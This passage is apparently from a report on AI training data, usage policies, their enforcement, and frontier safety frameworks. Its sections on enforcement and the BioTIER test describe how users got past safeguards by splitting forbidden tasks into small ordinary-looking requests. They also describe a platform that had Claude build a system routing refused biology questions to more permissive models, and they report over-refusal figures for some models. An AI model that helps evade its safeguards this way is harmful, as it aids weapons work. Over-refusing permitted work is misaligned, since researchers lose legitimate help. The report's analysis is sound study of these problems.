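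Objections rose sharply in the last year of the study. The share of text from the largest sources that came from sites completely barring at least one AI-related crawler rose from less than 3% to 20–33%. Owners evidently objected most to OpenAI, the company they had heard most about. In one dataset, C4, sites that supplied 25.9% of the text from the largest sources had barred OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's.

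Many of these objections came too late to keep pages out of C4, which consists of pages that a crawler collected in April 2019, before most owners had any reason to think about AI training. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier lack of an objection as consent.

The file is also crude, because it lets owners specify crawlers and pages but not purposes. The owner of a chemistry site can't use it to allow training for a homework assistant but forbid training for a model that helps with weapons. Owners can write such conditions into their terms of service, but most crawlers ignore those.

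### Chats with AI systems

Chats are more personal than web pages, and the company that collects them often develops models too. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not by default train its models on consumers' chats. It then changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from free and paid personal accounts unless the user opted out. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and the switch that gave permission was on by default. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Business accounts kept their existing terms.

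Anthropic limited the change to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. People who had shared private information with Claude under the earlier terms and never resumed those chats therefore kept the protection they had been promised. But an opt-out requires users to act, and many people leave default settings unchanged.

Anthropic said that using the chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately and wrongly flag fewer harmless conversations, as well as make its models better at tasks such as coding. The claim about detection is plausible, since a classifier needs realistic examples of both harmful and harmless conversations. Concern about misuse can thus lead a lab to use more data as well as to leave data out, and in this case the lab also had a commercial interest in using more.

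The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users talk to invented characters, including "therapists", and some had discussed self-harm and eating disorders. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to sell its platform with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

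The states pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the buyer would also get users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked.

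The contract supports the states' concern about the lack of limits. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, had not committed to any privacy or safety rules after the sale. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent.

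Character.AI says its privacy policy already allowed such a transfer. This matters because, under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids selling personal data faces extra hurdles, including review by a consumer privacy ombudsman. Federal officials and many of the states had asked for an ombudsman. The judge did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

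Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.ai then announced that the sale would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it also denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer and said the chats would be transferred so that existing users could keep using the service. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

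If the buyer only runs the service, the data serves much the same purpose as before. The states object that nothing would limit the buyer to that use. Excluding minors' data is a real concession, but it came after 42 attorneys general had objected, so it is better evidence of outside pressure than of the company's foresight.

### Purpose limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of personal data through a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must specify why it is collecting personal data, and may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation considers how closely it relates to the old one, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and its safeguards. If the new purpose is incompatible, the organisation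 generally needs people's consent or a specific law that allows it. The regulation is more lenient towards scientific research and statistics if there are suitable safeguards.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about an eating disorder. The company can store the message to continue the conversation, since that is why the person wrote it. Using it to detect users at risk goes further but is still closely related. Training a general-purpose model on it is much less related to the original conversation, and selling it to an advertiser would be very hard to justify.

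Training makes the rule harder to apply because data collected for one purpose can give a model abilities that serve many. A company can state its purpose as "improving our models", but users learn little from that about what the models will do. A model that learns from thousands of conversations how to comfort a distressed person may also have learned how to manipulate one. The company may not have intended this, and users had no way to refuse the manipulative use while allowing the other.

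Training is also hard to undo. A user who changes their mind about Anthropic's terms can keep later chats out of training, but this doesn't change models already trained on their earlier chats. A buyer of Character.AI would get its models as well as its chats. If the company trained any of those models on minors' conversations, withholding the minors' accounts from the buyer wouldn't remove what the models had learned.

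The rule protects personal data, and whether a trained model still contains any depends on the model and on what people can extract from it. An ability the model learned from the data is not itself personal data, so the original purpose may no longer limit how people use that ability. Such conditions are easily lost in practice. Most people who shared models trained on MS-Celeb-1M dropped Microsoft's ban on commercial use, and Peng and colleagues quote developers who assumed that a dataset's licence didn't apply to models trained on it.

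Dataset creators could close part of this gap by writing conditions that explicitly cover trained models. Peng and colleagues point to the Montreal Data License, which lets them do so. These conditions would still be difficult to enforce, because it is hard to prove what data someone used to train a commercial model.

Purpose limitation also doesn't cover much of the data that matters most for misuse, such as virus genomes and code that exploits software flaws, because it applies only to personal data. A lab could follow the rule and still train a model on material that would help someone build a weapon.

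### Which uses collectors could have foreseen

Collectors often defend themselves by saying that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and there is good evidence for this. When Labeled Faces in the Wild appeared in 2007, face recognition worked too badly on everyday photographs to have much commercial use, and the dataset's creators could hardly have predicted software for recognising people in pandemic masks. Serious ethical concerns about the dataset emerged more than a decade later. Peng and colleagues also conclude that harms are hard to anticipate when people create a dataset.

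Collectors can foresee the general kind of use without predicting the exact one. Researchers build a benchmark for a task that software can't yet do well, hoping that it soon will. If it does, commercial use is likely, and Peng and colleagues note that creators can anticipate this. Someone who built a face recognition benchmark in 2007 could have expected police forces and shops to want the technology, even without knowing which companies would later use the benchmark.

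The defence that creators could not foresee later uses fails almost completely for DukeMTMC. Its creators wrote in 2016 that their performance measures suited applications such as "sports, security, or surveillance". They had foreseen surveillance and presented it as a reason the work was useful. A datasheet question about what else people might do with the data would not have told them anything new. They needed someone to ask whether that use was acceptable and whether the people on campus had agreed to it.

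LAION's case is less clear-cut, because it could have foreseen the problem but would have found it harder to fix than a large company would. Anyone who collects billions of links from the open web should expect some to lead to illegal images, and Hendrix (2023) notes that earlier research had criticised the "dubious curation" of large training datasets. PhotoDNA already existed, but it is proprietary, so a small nonprofit would have needed Microsoft's cooperation or a partner with access.

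Character.AI argues that its privacy policy provided for a transfer of its chats, so it can't claim that it failed to foresee one, though its users are much more likely to have been surprised.

Judging these cases afterwards risks hindsight bias, because tracing studies concentrate on uses that happened and caused concern, and seldom mention the many equally plausible uses that never occurred. If collectors had to guard against all of them, they might publish very little. A fairer test is whether the use was an obvious extension of the stated task, or one that people in the field were already discussing. By that test, collectors could reasonably have been expected to foresee surveillance as a use for a dataset about tracking people between cameras, but not masked-face recognition as a use for a set of news photographs from 2007.

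Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset creators also respond to uses they didn't foresee by monitoring how people use a dataset, updating its terms, and requiring permission for any derivative outside an approved list. This would have helped with DukeMTMC, where one derivative accounted for most of the later use. But dataset creators told the researchers that their work already earns too little credit, and that such duties would make it even less attractive.

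Peng and colleagues also tentatively suggest that conferences review dataset proposals before anyone collects the data. A review at that stage could change what the creators collect, and it would leave a dated record of which uses they had considered. Reviewers would sometimes miss a later use, as the creators do.

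## Usage policies: what they forbid, how they change and how they are enforced

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has more control over later use than someone who publishes a dataset. It can forbid certain uses, watch for violations and cut off offenders. Customers accept the usage policy as part of their contract. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, contrasts such policies with a model card's list of out-of-scope uses, which is not binding.

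A usage policy can also influence training. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company said it had reduced the amount of some content in its pretraining data that violated its usage policies. OpenAI's example was erotic text, so this is better evidence of concern about offensive output than about weapons. But it does show that OpenAI used its rules for customers to help decide what the model should learn.

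### Bans, conditions and exceptions

The bans in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, cover weapons, malicious hacking, fraud, election interference, the sexual exploitation of children and much else. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers similar ground in more detail. Its weapons section has six clauses, one of which forbids altering a biological agent to make it deadlier, more transmissible or harder to treat.

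Developers attach conditions to some other uses. Anthropic lets a bank use Claude to help decide on a loan, for example, but a qualified person must review the recommendation before the bank refuses anyone, and the bank must tell the applicant that it used AI. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a person must be able to stop it at any time. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing, credit or migration without human review. These conditions mostly guard against mistakes and unfair treatment by customers who mean no harm, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer considered misuse.

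Each developer also makes exceptions. The table below includes Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama, its family of downloadable models.

| Developer | Weapons and military use | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans developing, buying or using weapons; requires approval for national security work | Case by case, for a specific partner and use |
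| Anthropic | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for aiming or firing them | Adjusted safeguards for verified security and life science users; tailored contracts for some governments |
| Google | No specific clause; bans content that facilitates violence, terrorism or illegal activity | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or where public benefit substantially outweighs harm |
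| Meta (Llama) | Bans military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses | Governments, researchers and others may apply to Meta |

Exceptions make it hard to tell from a policy what a developer permits. Anthropic's public ban on weapons software applies to ordinary customers, but a government agency may have negotiated different terms in a contract that outsiders can't read. Google's exception for substantial public benefit could cover almost anything Google considers worthwhile.

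Some bans also protect the developer's business. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using a model's answers to train other models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI cites the risk of misuse, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports this with the company's own research, which found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

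The wording of OpenAI's ban suggests that it is also about competition, since it applies to models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. A rule meant only to prevent misuse would cover any capable model without good safeguards, and would not need to cover a rival that had them.

### Two surveys from 2024

Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released their main models openly, and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic had the most, 69, while OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each and the startup Writer had 14.

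The most common bans were on misinformation and harassment, which 26 developers explicitly prohibited. Only seven explicitly prohibited weapons, and only seven explicitly prohibited surveillance. Klyman counted a ban only if its wording nearly matched the category, so a developer that prohibited "violence" or "illegal activity" would not count as banning weapons. The low figure still suggests that in early 2024 most developers wrote their policies with the problems of social media in mind.

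*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. It listed all 314 risks named in these documents and grouped them into 45 broader categories. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of those categories.

A longer list of bans doesn't necessarily show more concern about misuse. DeepSeek covered the most categories and was the only one of the nine that operated in all three jurisdictions. Chinese regulators require companies to prohibit "subverting state power", a ban the researchers regard as censorship. The study measured only what developers wrote, and the researchers caution that banning a use does not show how hard a company works to prevent it.

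The surveys' main findings are partly out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic now explicitly ban weapons and many kinds of surveillance. Google bans tracking people without their consent but still has no clause on weapons. In 2024, only six of the 13 sets of company policies in the second survey explicitly covered AI systems operating unsafely without human control. Anthropic now has detailed rules for robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, as one would expect now that customers use models as agents.

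Klyman's complaint that developers rarely reveal how they enforce their policies is also less true now, at least of Anthropic. His observation that developers alone decide what is acceptable still holds for most uses.

### How policies change

OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies goes back to 2021. The company at first reviewed customers' applications before they could go live. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and the next month it stopped requiring them to register their applications, planning instead to look for violations with automated and manual methods. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT. Reviewing each application in advance would have been hard to sustain with millions of users, but it had required someone to consider misuse before a product launched. OpenAI has now restored advance approval for national security work and for companies that resell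 access to its models.

Developers often describe policy changes as clarifications. When Google introduced its current policy in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it said the update contained no new policies, although the update added the exceptions for educational and artistic work. Anthropic likewise said in its August 2025 *Usage policy update* that its new wording on surveillance did not change what it allowed. These descriptions may be accurate, but they rarely explain what prompted the change.

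Misuse probably prompted Anthropic to change its clause on weapons. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves the wording in force in April. It forbade designing weapons and ways to deliver them, but did not mention targeting software or drones. In September Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and to build an armed drone swarm. The version that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November specifically bans mounting weapons on drones, as well as software for targeting and fire control.

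The new wording came after these cases and closely matches them, so the two are likely connected, though Anthropic had already banned these users under the old clause. The change therefore clarified the rule more than it tightened it. The timing is also evidence that Anthropic learned from customers' misuse rather than foreseeing it.

### The retreat from bans on military use

Since 2024, four developers have relaxed or defended a limit on military use. Because armed forces are also valuable customers, military use is a good case for studying why developers change their policies.

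In January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed "military and warfare" from the list of prohibited uses, though it still banned weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI said only that the new policy was clearer and gave more guidance on particular services. When journalists asked about the removal, the company replied that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This reply cited what a customer wanted, and OpenAI didn't argue that military misuse had become less likely.

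In November 2024, Meta offered Llama to US defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, without removing the ban on military use from its policy. TechRadar noted the conflict at the time. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from the following year, still contains the ban, which applies to everyone Meta has not exempted. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to contact it if their intended use is prohibited.

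Meta gave the US military access to Llama soon after researchers found evidence that the model was already in use for Chinese defence work. PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* presents the decision as a response to concern that Llama was helping foreign adversaries. Misuse thus contributed to Meta's decision to permit more uses. Its ban on military use had not stopped people in China who could download the model and ignore the terms, but it had restrained American contractors who would have obeyed them.

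In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The promise was part of Google's principles for its own work, and its usage policy for customers contained no military ban. Google's executives cited competition between countries for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The change also let Google compete with other companies for defence contracts.

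### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, by contrast, kept two limits when the Pentagon, a large customer, demanded that it drop them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security by 27 February, which could discourage federal agencies and defence contractors from buying its products.

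Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (summarised by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

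The government argued, and the appeals court's majority accepted, that Anthropic was a security risk because it could influence its own models. Armed forces need to know that a tool will work in a crisis, and a supplier that objects to an operation might be able to change how the tool behaves. There is also a democratic argument that the law should decide what soldiers may do with software, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

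Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for certain purposes and say why. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Labeling the company a danger to national security goes much further, and the California court agreed that the government had used the designation to punish it. Legality is also a weak safeguard if the law has not caught up with the technology. Surveillance rules written when analysts had to read intercepted messages themselves may permit far more once a model can read all of them.

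OpenAI accepted a broader permission. The contract language it published lets the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, use its system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends largely on rules the government can change, although the contract cites a dated version of the main directive. OpenAI argued that it offered better protection than labs that had loosened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

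OpenAI has since set its own limits in its principles for national security partnerships, which it incorporated into its usage policy in November. It rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment. These limits sound similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not categorically exclude offensive operations or targeting, and it says appropriate judgment need not involve a human decision on every action. OpenAI attributes the change in its approach to new capabilities, better safeguards and a changed threat environment, and argues that accountable governments should make hard decisions about force and privacy.

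Anthropic's refusal is among the best evidence that any developer put concern about harmful use ahead of a customer's wishes, because the company accepted a serious and public loss. It may also have hoped to keep the trust of its staff and other customers, but it could not have been confident that this would make up for the loss. But the evidence covers only two uses. Anthropic was already willing to supply the military for many others, and it tailors its restrictions for some government customers.

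### Whether the terms are enforceable in court

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers could enforce most of these rules through US courts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A licence normally gives permission to use something that the licensor owns. Developers probably own no copyright in what their models write, and perhaps none in the models' parameters, which a court could regard as purely functional.
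2. Without copyright, a developer must rely mainly on contract law, which the US states make. Federal copyright law overrides some state claims, and recent rulings may let it override contracts that restrict the use of uncopyrightable material.
3. Other federal laws offer limited help. They include the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which deals partly with breaking digital locks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers.
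4. Users have repeatedly broken the terms, but when Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order over it. Developers had only suspended accounts.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that the enforceability of such terms is questionable, not that every term is void. They expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful use. The lack of lawsuits is their least persuasive argument, because a developer may have a sound claim against a fraudster and still not sue if the fraudster is anonymous, lives abroad or has no money.

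Henderson and Lemley also see advantages in weak terms, because strict ones can discourage honest research and let companies control material that nobody owns. Klyman raises a similar concern about researchers. OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so someone who probes its models for dangerous behaviour without permission risks losing access. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those directly, though they accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse in the meantime.

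Developers seldom need a court to enforce their policies. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects of a violation, and its classifiers can block a request before the model answers. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A ban takes effect immediately, even if the company doesn't know the user's name.

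This reply is convincing for models on a developer's own servers, but not for downloaded ones. Anyone can run a copy of Llama without a Meta account, so Meta has no account to suspend and is left with only the doubtful legal claim. This matters for public policy because, when a US agency asked in 2024 how open models might affect rights and safety, Meta pointed to the prohibitions in its Llama 2 policy. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to take such assurances at face value before a court has tested them.

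### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes in unusual detail how a developer enforces its usage policy. It covers abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage and fake dating apps. Five cases involve biology. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

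| Research | What happened on Claude | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research documents | Highly concerning, partly because a military institute was to do the work |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Two weaker models helped with planning, analysis and writing for weeks | Dangerous research, but limited and mostly clerical help |
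| How orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Dual-use; not blocked, given its focus on weakening the virus |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Largely unblocked | Aimed at painkillers, but also usable for paralysing agents |
| Redesigning various toxins for a national programme | Largely unblocked | Mostly medical in its stated aims, but the researcher asked for vague progress reports |

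None of these researchers said they wanted to make a weapon, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The company withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Much of the work would look the same whether the aim was a vaccine or a weapon.

Anthropic therefore relied heavily on circumstances, including where the work would take place, who was paying for it and whether the user was hiding something. In the chikungunya case, the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute, and they reached Claude through a platform that disguised its users' location. The bird flu researcher used a rented US server and a randomly named email account. Hiding one's location is weaker evidence of bad intent than it sounds,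 because any scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve would have to do so to use Claude.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. Evasion is much easier to prove than an intention to build weapons, and Anthropic did not have to decide whether the science was acceptable. But this also means that a researcher with the same project in a supported country might have kept access.

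Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from reproducing known weapons with catastrophic potential, so it did not block the toxin work, in which experts were working on new compounds. A classifier broad enough to stop them would also block people who are developing painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

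ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) emphasises the blocked chikungunya request, but the operator was back within days of Anthropic banning the accounts in May. The operator then had Claude write much of the code for a system that sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, describing the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results. A ban can delay and inconvenience a user, but it doesn't keep out someone willing to open new accounts.

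### Splitting up a forbidden task

The same report shows how people get past safeguards simply by splitting up the work. An Iranian user asked Claude for help with tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user asked for small, ordinary-looking programming tasks instead.

A group in northern Yemen used a similar method to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, concealing the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

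Usage policies forbid certain purposes, which are hard to detect because classifiers mostly process individual requests. For example, code that stabilizes a rocket may differ little from code that stabilizes a hobbyist's drone. To enforce a rule about purposes, a developer has to connect a customer's activity over several weeks, which requires keeping records of their conversations and having people examine them. Customers with good reasons for confidentiality may object to both the record-keeping and the examination.

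### BioTIER: testing refusals from outside

Outsiders can ask a developer's models forbidden questions and count the refusals, though they can't see its investigations. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for biology in *BioTIER*. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and the team put each one to each of 52 models ten times.

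The models should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from ordinary users. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The other 149 concern research that the team would open to verified scientists. The models should answer the remaining 144 prompts, which are harmless, though many come close to dangerous subjects. Three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether an answer contained what the user had asked for.

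| Model | Open-weight | Risky prompts refused, first run | Re-run, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 47.1% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | Yes | 33.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 28.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 5.6% | – |

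No open-weight model refused half of the risky prompts. The one that refused most often was gpt-oss, whose pretraining data OpenAI had also filtered. Developers of downloadable models cannot rely on a separate classifier, because users can leave it out, so refusals have to come from the model itself.

Closed models varied almost as widely. Every developer in the table prohibits serious harm in some form, so the written policies are a poor guide to what the models will do. Anthropic's own models also differ widely. The bird flu researcher used two of them, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which refused 41.1%. This fits Anthropic's claim that its safeguards push such users towards weaker models, but it also means the company had left those models much less protected.

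Strict refusals also blocked harmless requests. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so a biology student would seldom be refused, but a biosecurity researcher often would. Developers can also lose business because of such refusals.

Enforcement can change quickly without any change to the written policy. In the July results, Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved by 28 percentage points within weeks while still answering almost as many harmless prompts as before, apparently because Google began blocking requests before they reached the model. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. Developers can tighten or loosen their safeguards at any time, so a single test describes them only at the time it was run.

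One developer's strictness also does little to stop a person who can use another developer's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues call this switching between models "model shopping". The platform in the chikungunya case automated it by sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

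The test probably overstates how well the strictest models would resist a determined user. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up, whereas some of the people in Anthropic's cases spread their work over many sessions. The test may also overstate the danger from permissive models. It doesn't check whether their answers are correct or useful, so a model that gives a wrong protocol still counts as having failed to refuse.

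### Misuse that developers don't see

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic found no malicious use of its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The models' stronger safeguards may have kept abusers away, or abusers may have hidden their activity better. The published cases can't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic says they are not typical.

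Anthropic's monitoring has some known gaps. Anthropic has agreed not to retain data from certain business customers, and the chikungunya platform used access under such an agreement to hide the content of its requests. The platform's users were still reaching Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could include only accounts that Anthropic had connected to those institutions.

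The company also chooses what to publish. Parts of its report, such as the complaints about Chinese competitors that copy its models, support positions that benefit it commercially. But the report's admissions, including that Claude helped to build a system for getting around refusals, deserve more trust than its general assurances, because a company concerned only with its image would have left them out.

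Counts of detected misuse are a poor basis for comparing developers. A company that bans many accounts may attract more abusers or may look harder for them, and a company that reports nothing may not be looking. Downloaded models usually have no monitoring at all. The evidence that Llama was in use for Chinese defence work came from outside researchers, and Meta would have had no trace of similar projects whose authors published nothing.

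## Internal review: written procedures, outside checks and staff accounts

Outsiders can read a usage policy and test whether a model follows it, but companies decide in private what to train on and when a model is ready. Safety frameworks, in which developers link dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards, are the best public guides to those decisions. Companies write these documents in advance, so they are evidence of how a company plans to review its models but not of how any particular review went.

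### Who reviews a model

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse with its own threshold | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation |
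| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| What normally prompts a review | A report due every three to six months, or the release of a much more capable model | A planned release that might take a model past a threshold | A model reaching a threshold, before its release |

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, but Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of that model's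 hacking skills, so the company evidently reviews some misuse under procedures the policy doesn't describe.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

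OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

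Staff at OpenAI compile the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends whether to release the model and with what safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site that follows OpenAI's governance.

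California and the EU now require such frameworks by law, and OpenAI wrote a separate document to comply. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The law therefore seems to have widened the range of misuse that OpenAI formally assesses. OpenAI still thinks that, for many kinds of manipulation, monitoring after release works better than testing before release.

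Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds. The September 2025 version of the policy extended this requirement to some large-scale uses inside the company. Google's own governance bodies judge the argument, so the company assesses its own case, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do.

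A company can also rewrite its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic's commitments to delay have depended partly on what competitors do.

### When the review begins

In these frameworks, the three companies review models, but none commits to reviewing data or training tasks for misuse before a model learns from them. If forecasts point to a severe risk during development, OpenAI will choose an unfinished version to test, but that version has already learned from much of its training data. Anthropic's reports cover models it has released or its staff already use. Other developers follow a similar pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, lists the usual testing times as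 before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Anthropic's policy does mention training data, but for a different reason. The company plans to keep logs of its AI development and search them for data or training processes that conflict with its constitution, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Such a search might find examples that teach a model to deceive people, but it would probably not flag a collection of accurate virology papers, because nothing in them conflicts with the character Anthropic wants the model to have.

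OpenAI wrote in the 2025 revision of its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Leaving data out of training reduces risk by reducing capability, so reviewers who start from this position will tend to look for filters, monitoring and limits on access instead. The position is reasonable for dual-use knowledge, since a model that knows a lot of biology can help many more scientists than criminals.

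Reviewing models instead of data has good practical justifications. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do from a list of its sources, but testing the model gives them direct evidence. A lab may also use thousands of datasets, and reviewing each one fully would take experts away from testing the model. The main drawback is that the company has already paid for pretraining by the time reviewers learn that a model can provide dangerous information about viruses. The draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute address this by having developers forecast a model's abilities before training.

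A late review can still influence the next model. If testers find that a set of programming tasks has made a model much better at hacking, the company can leave those tasks out next time. The frameworks don't require this, and an outsider would have no way of knowing whether the company had done it.

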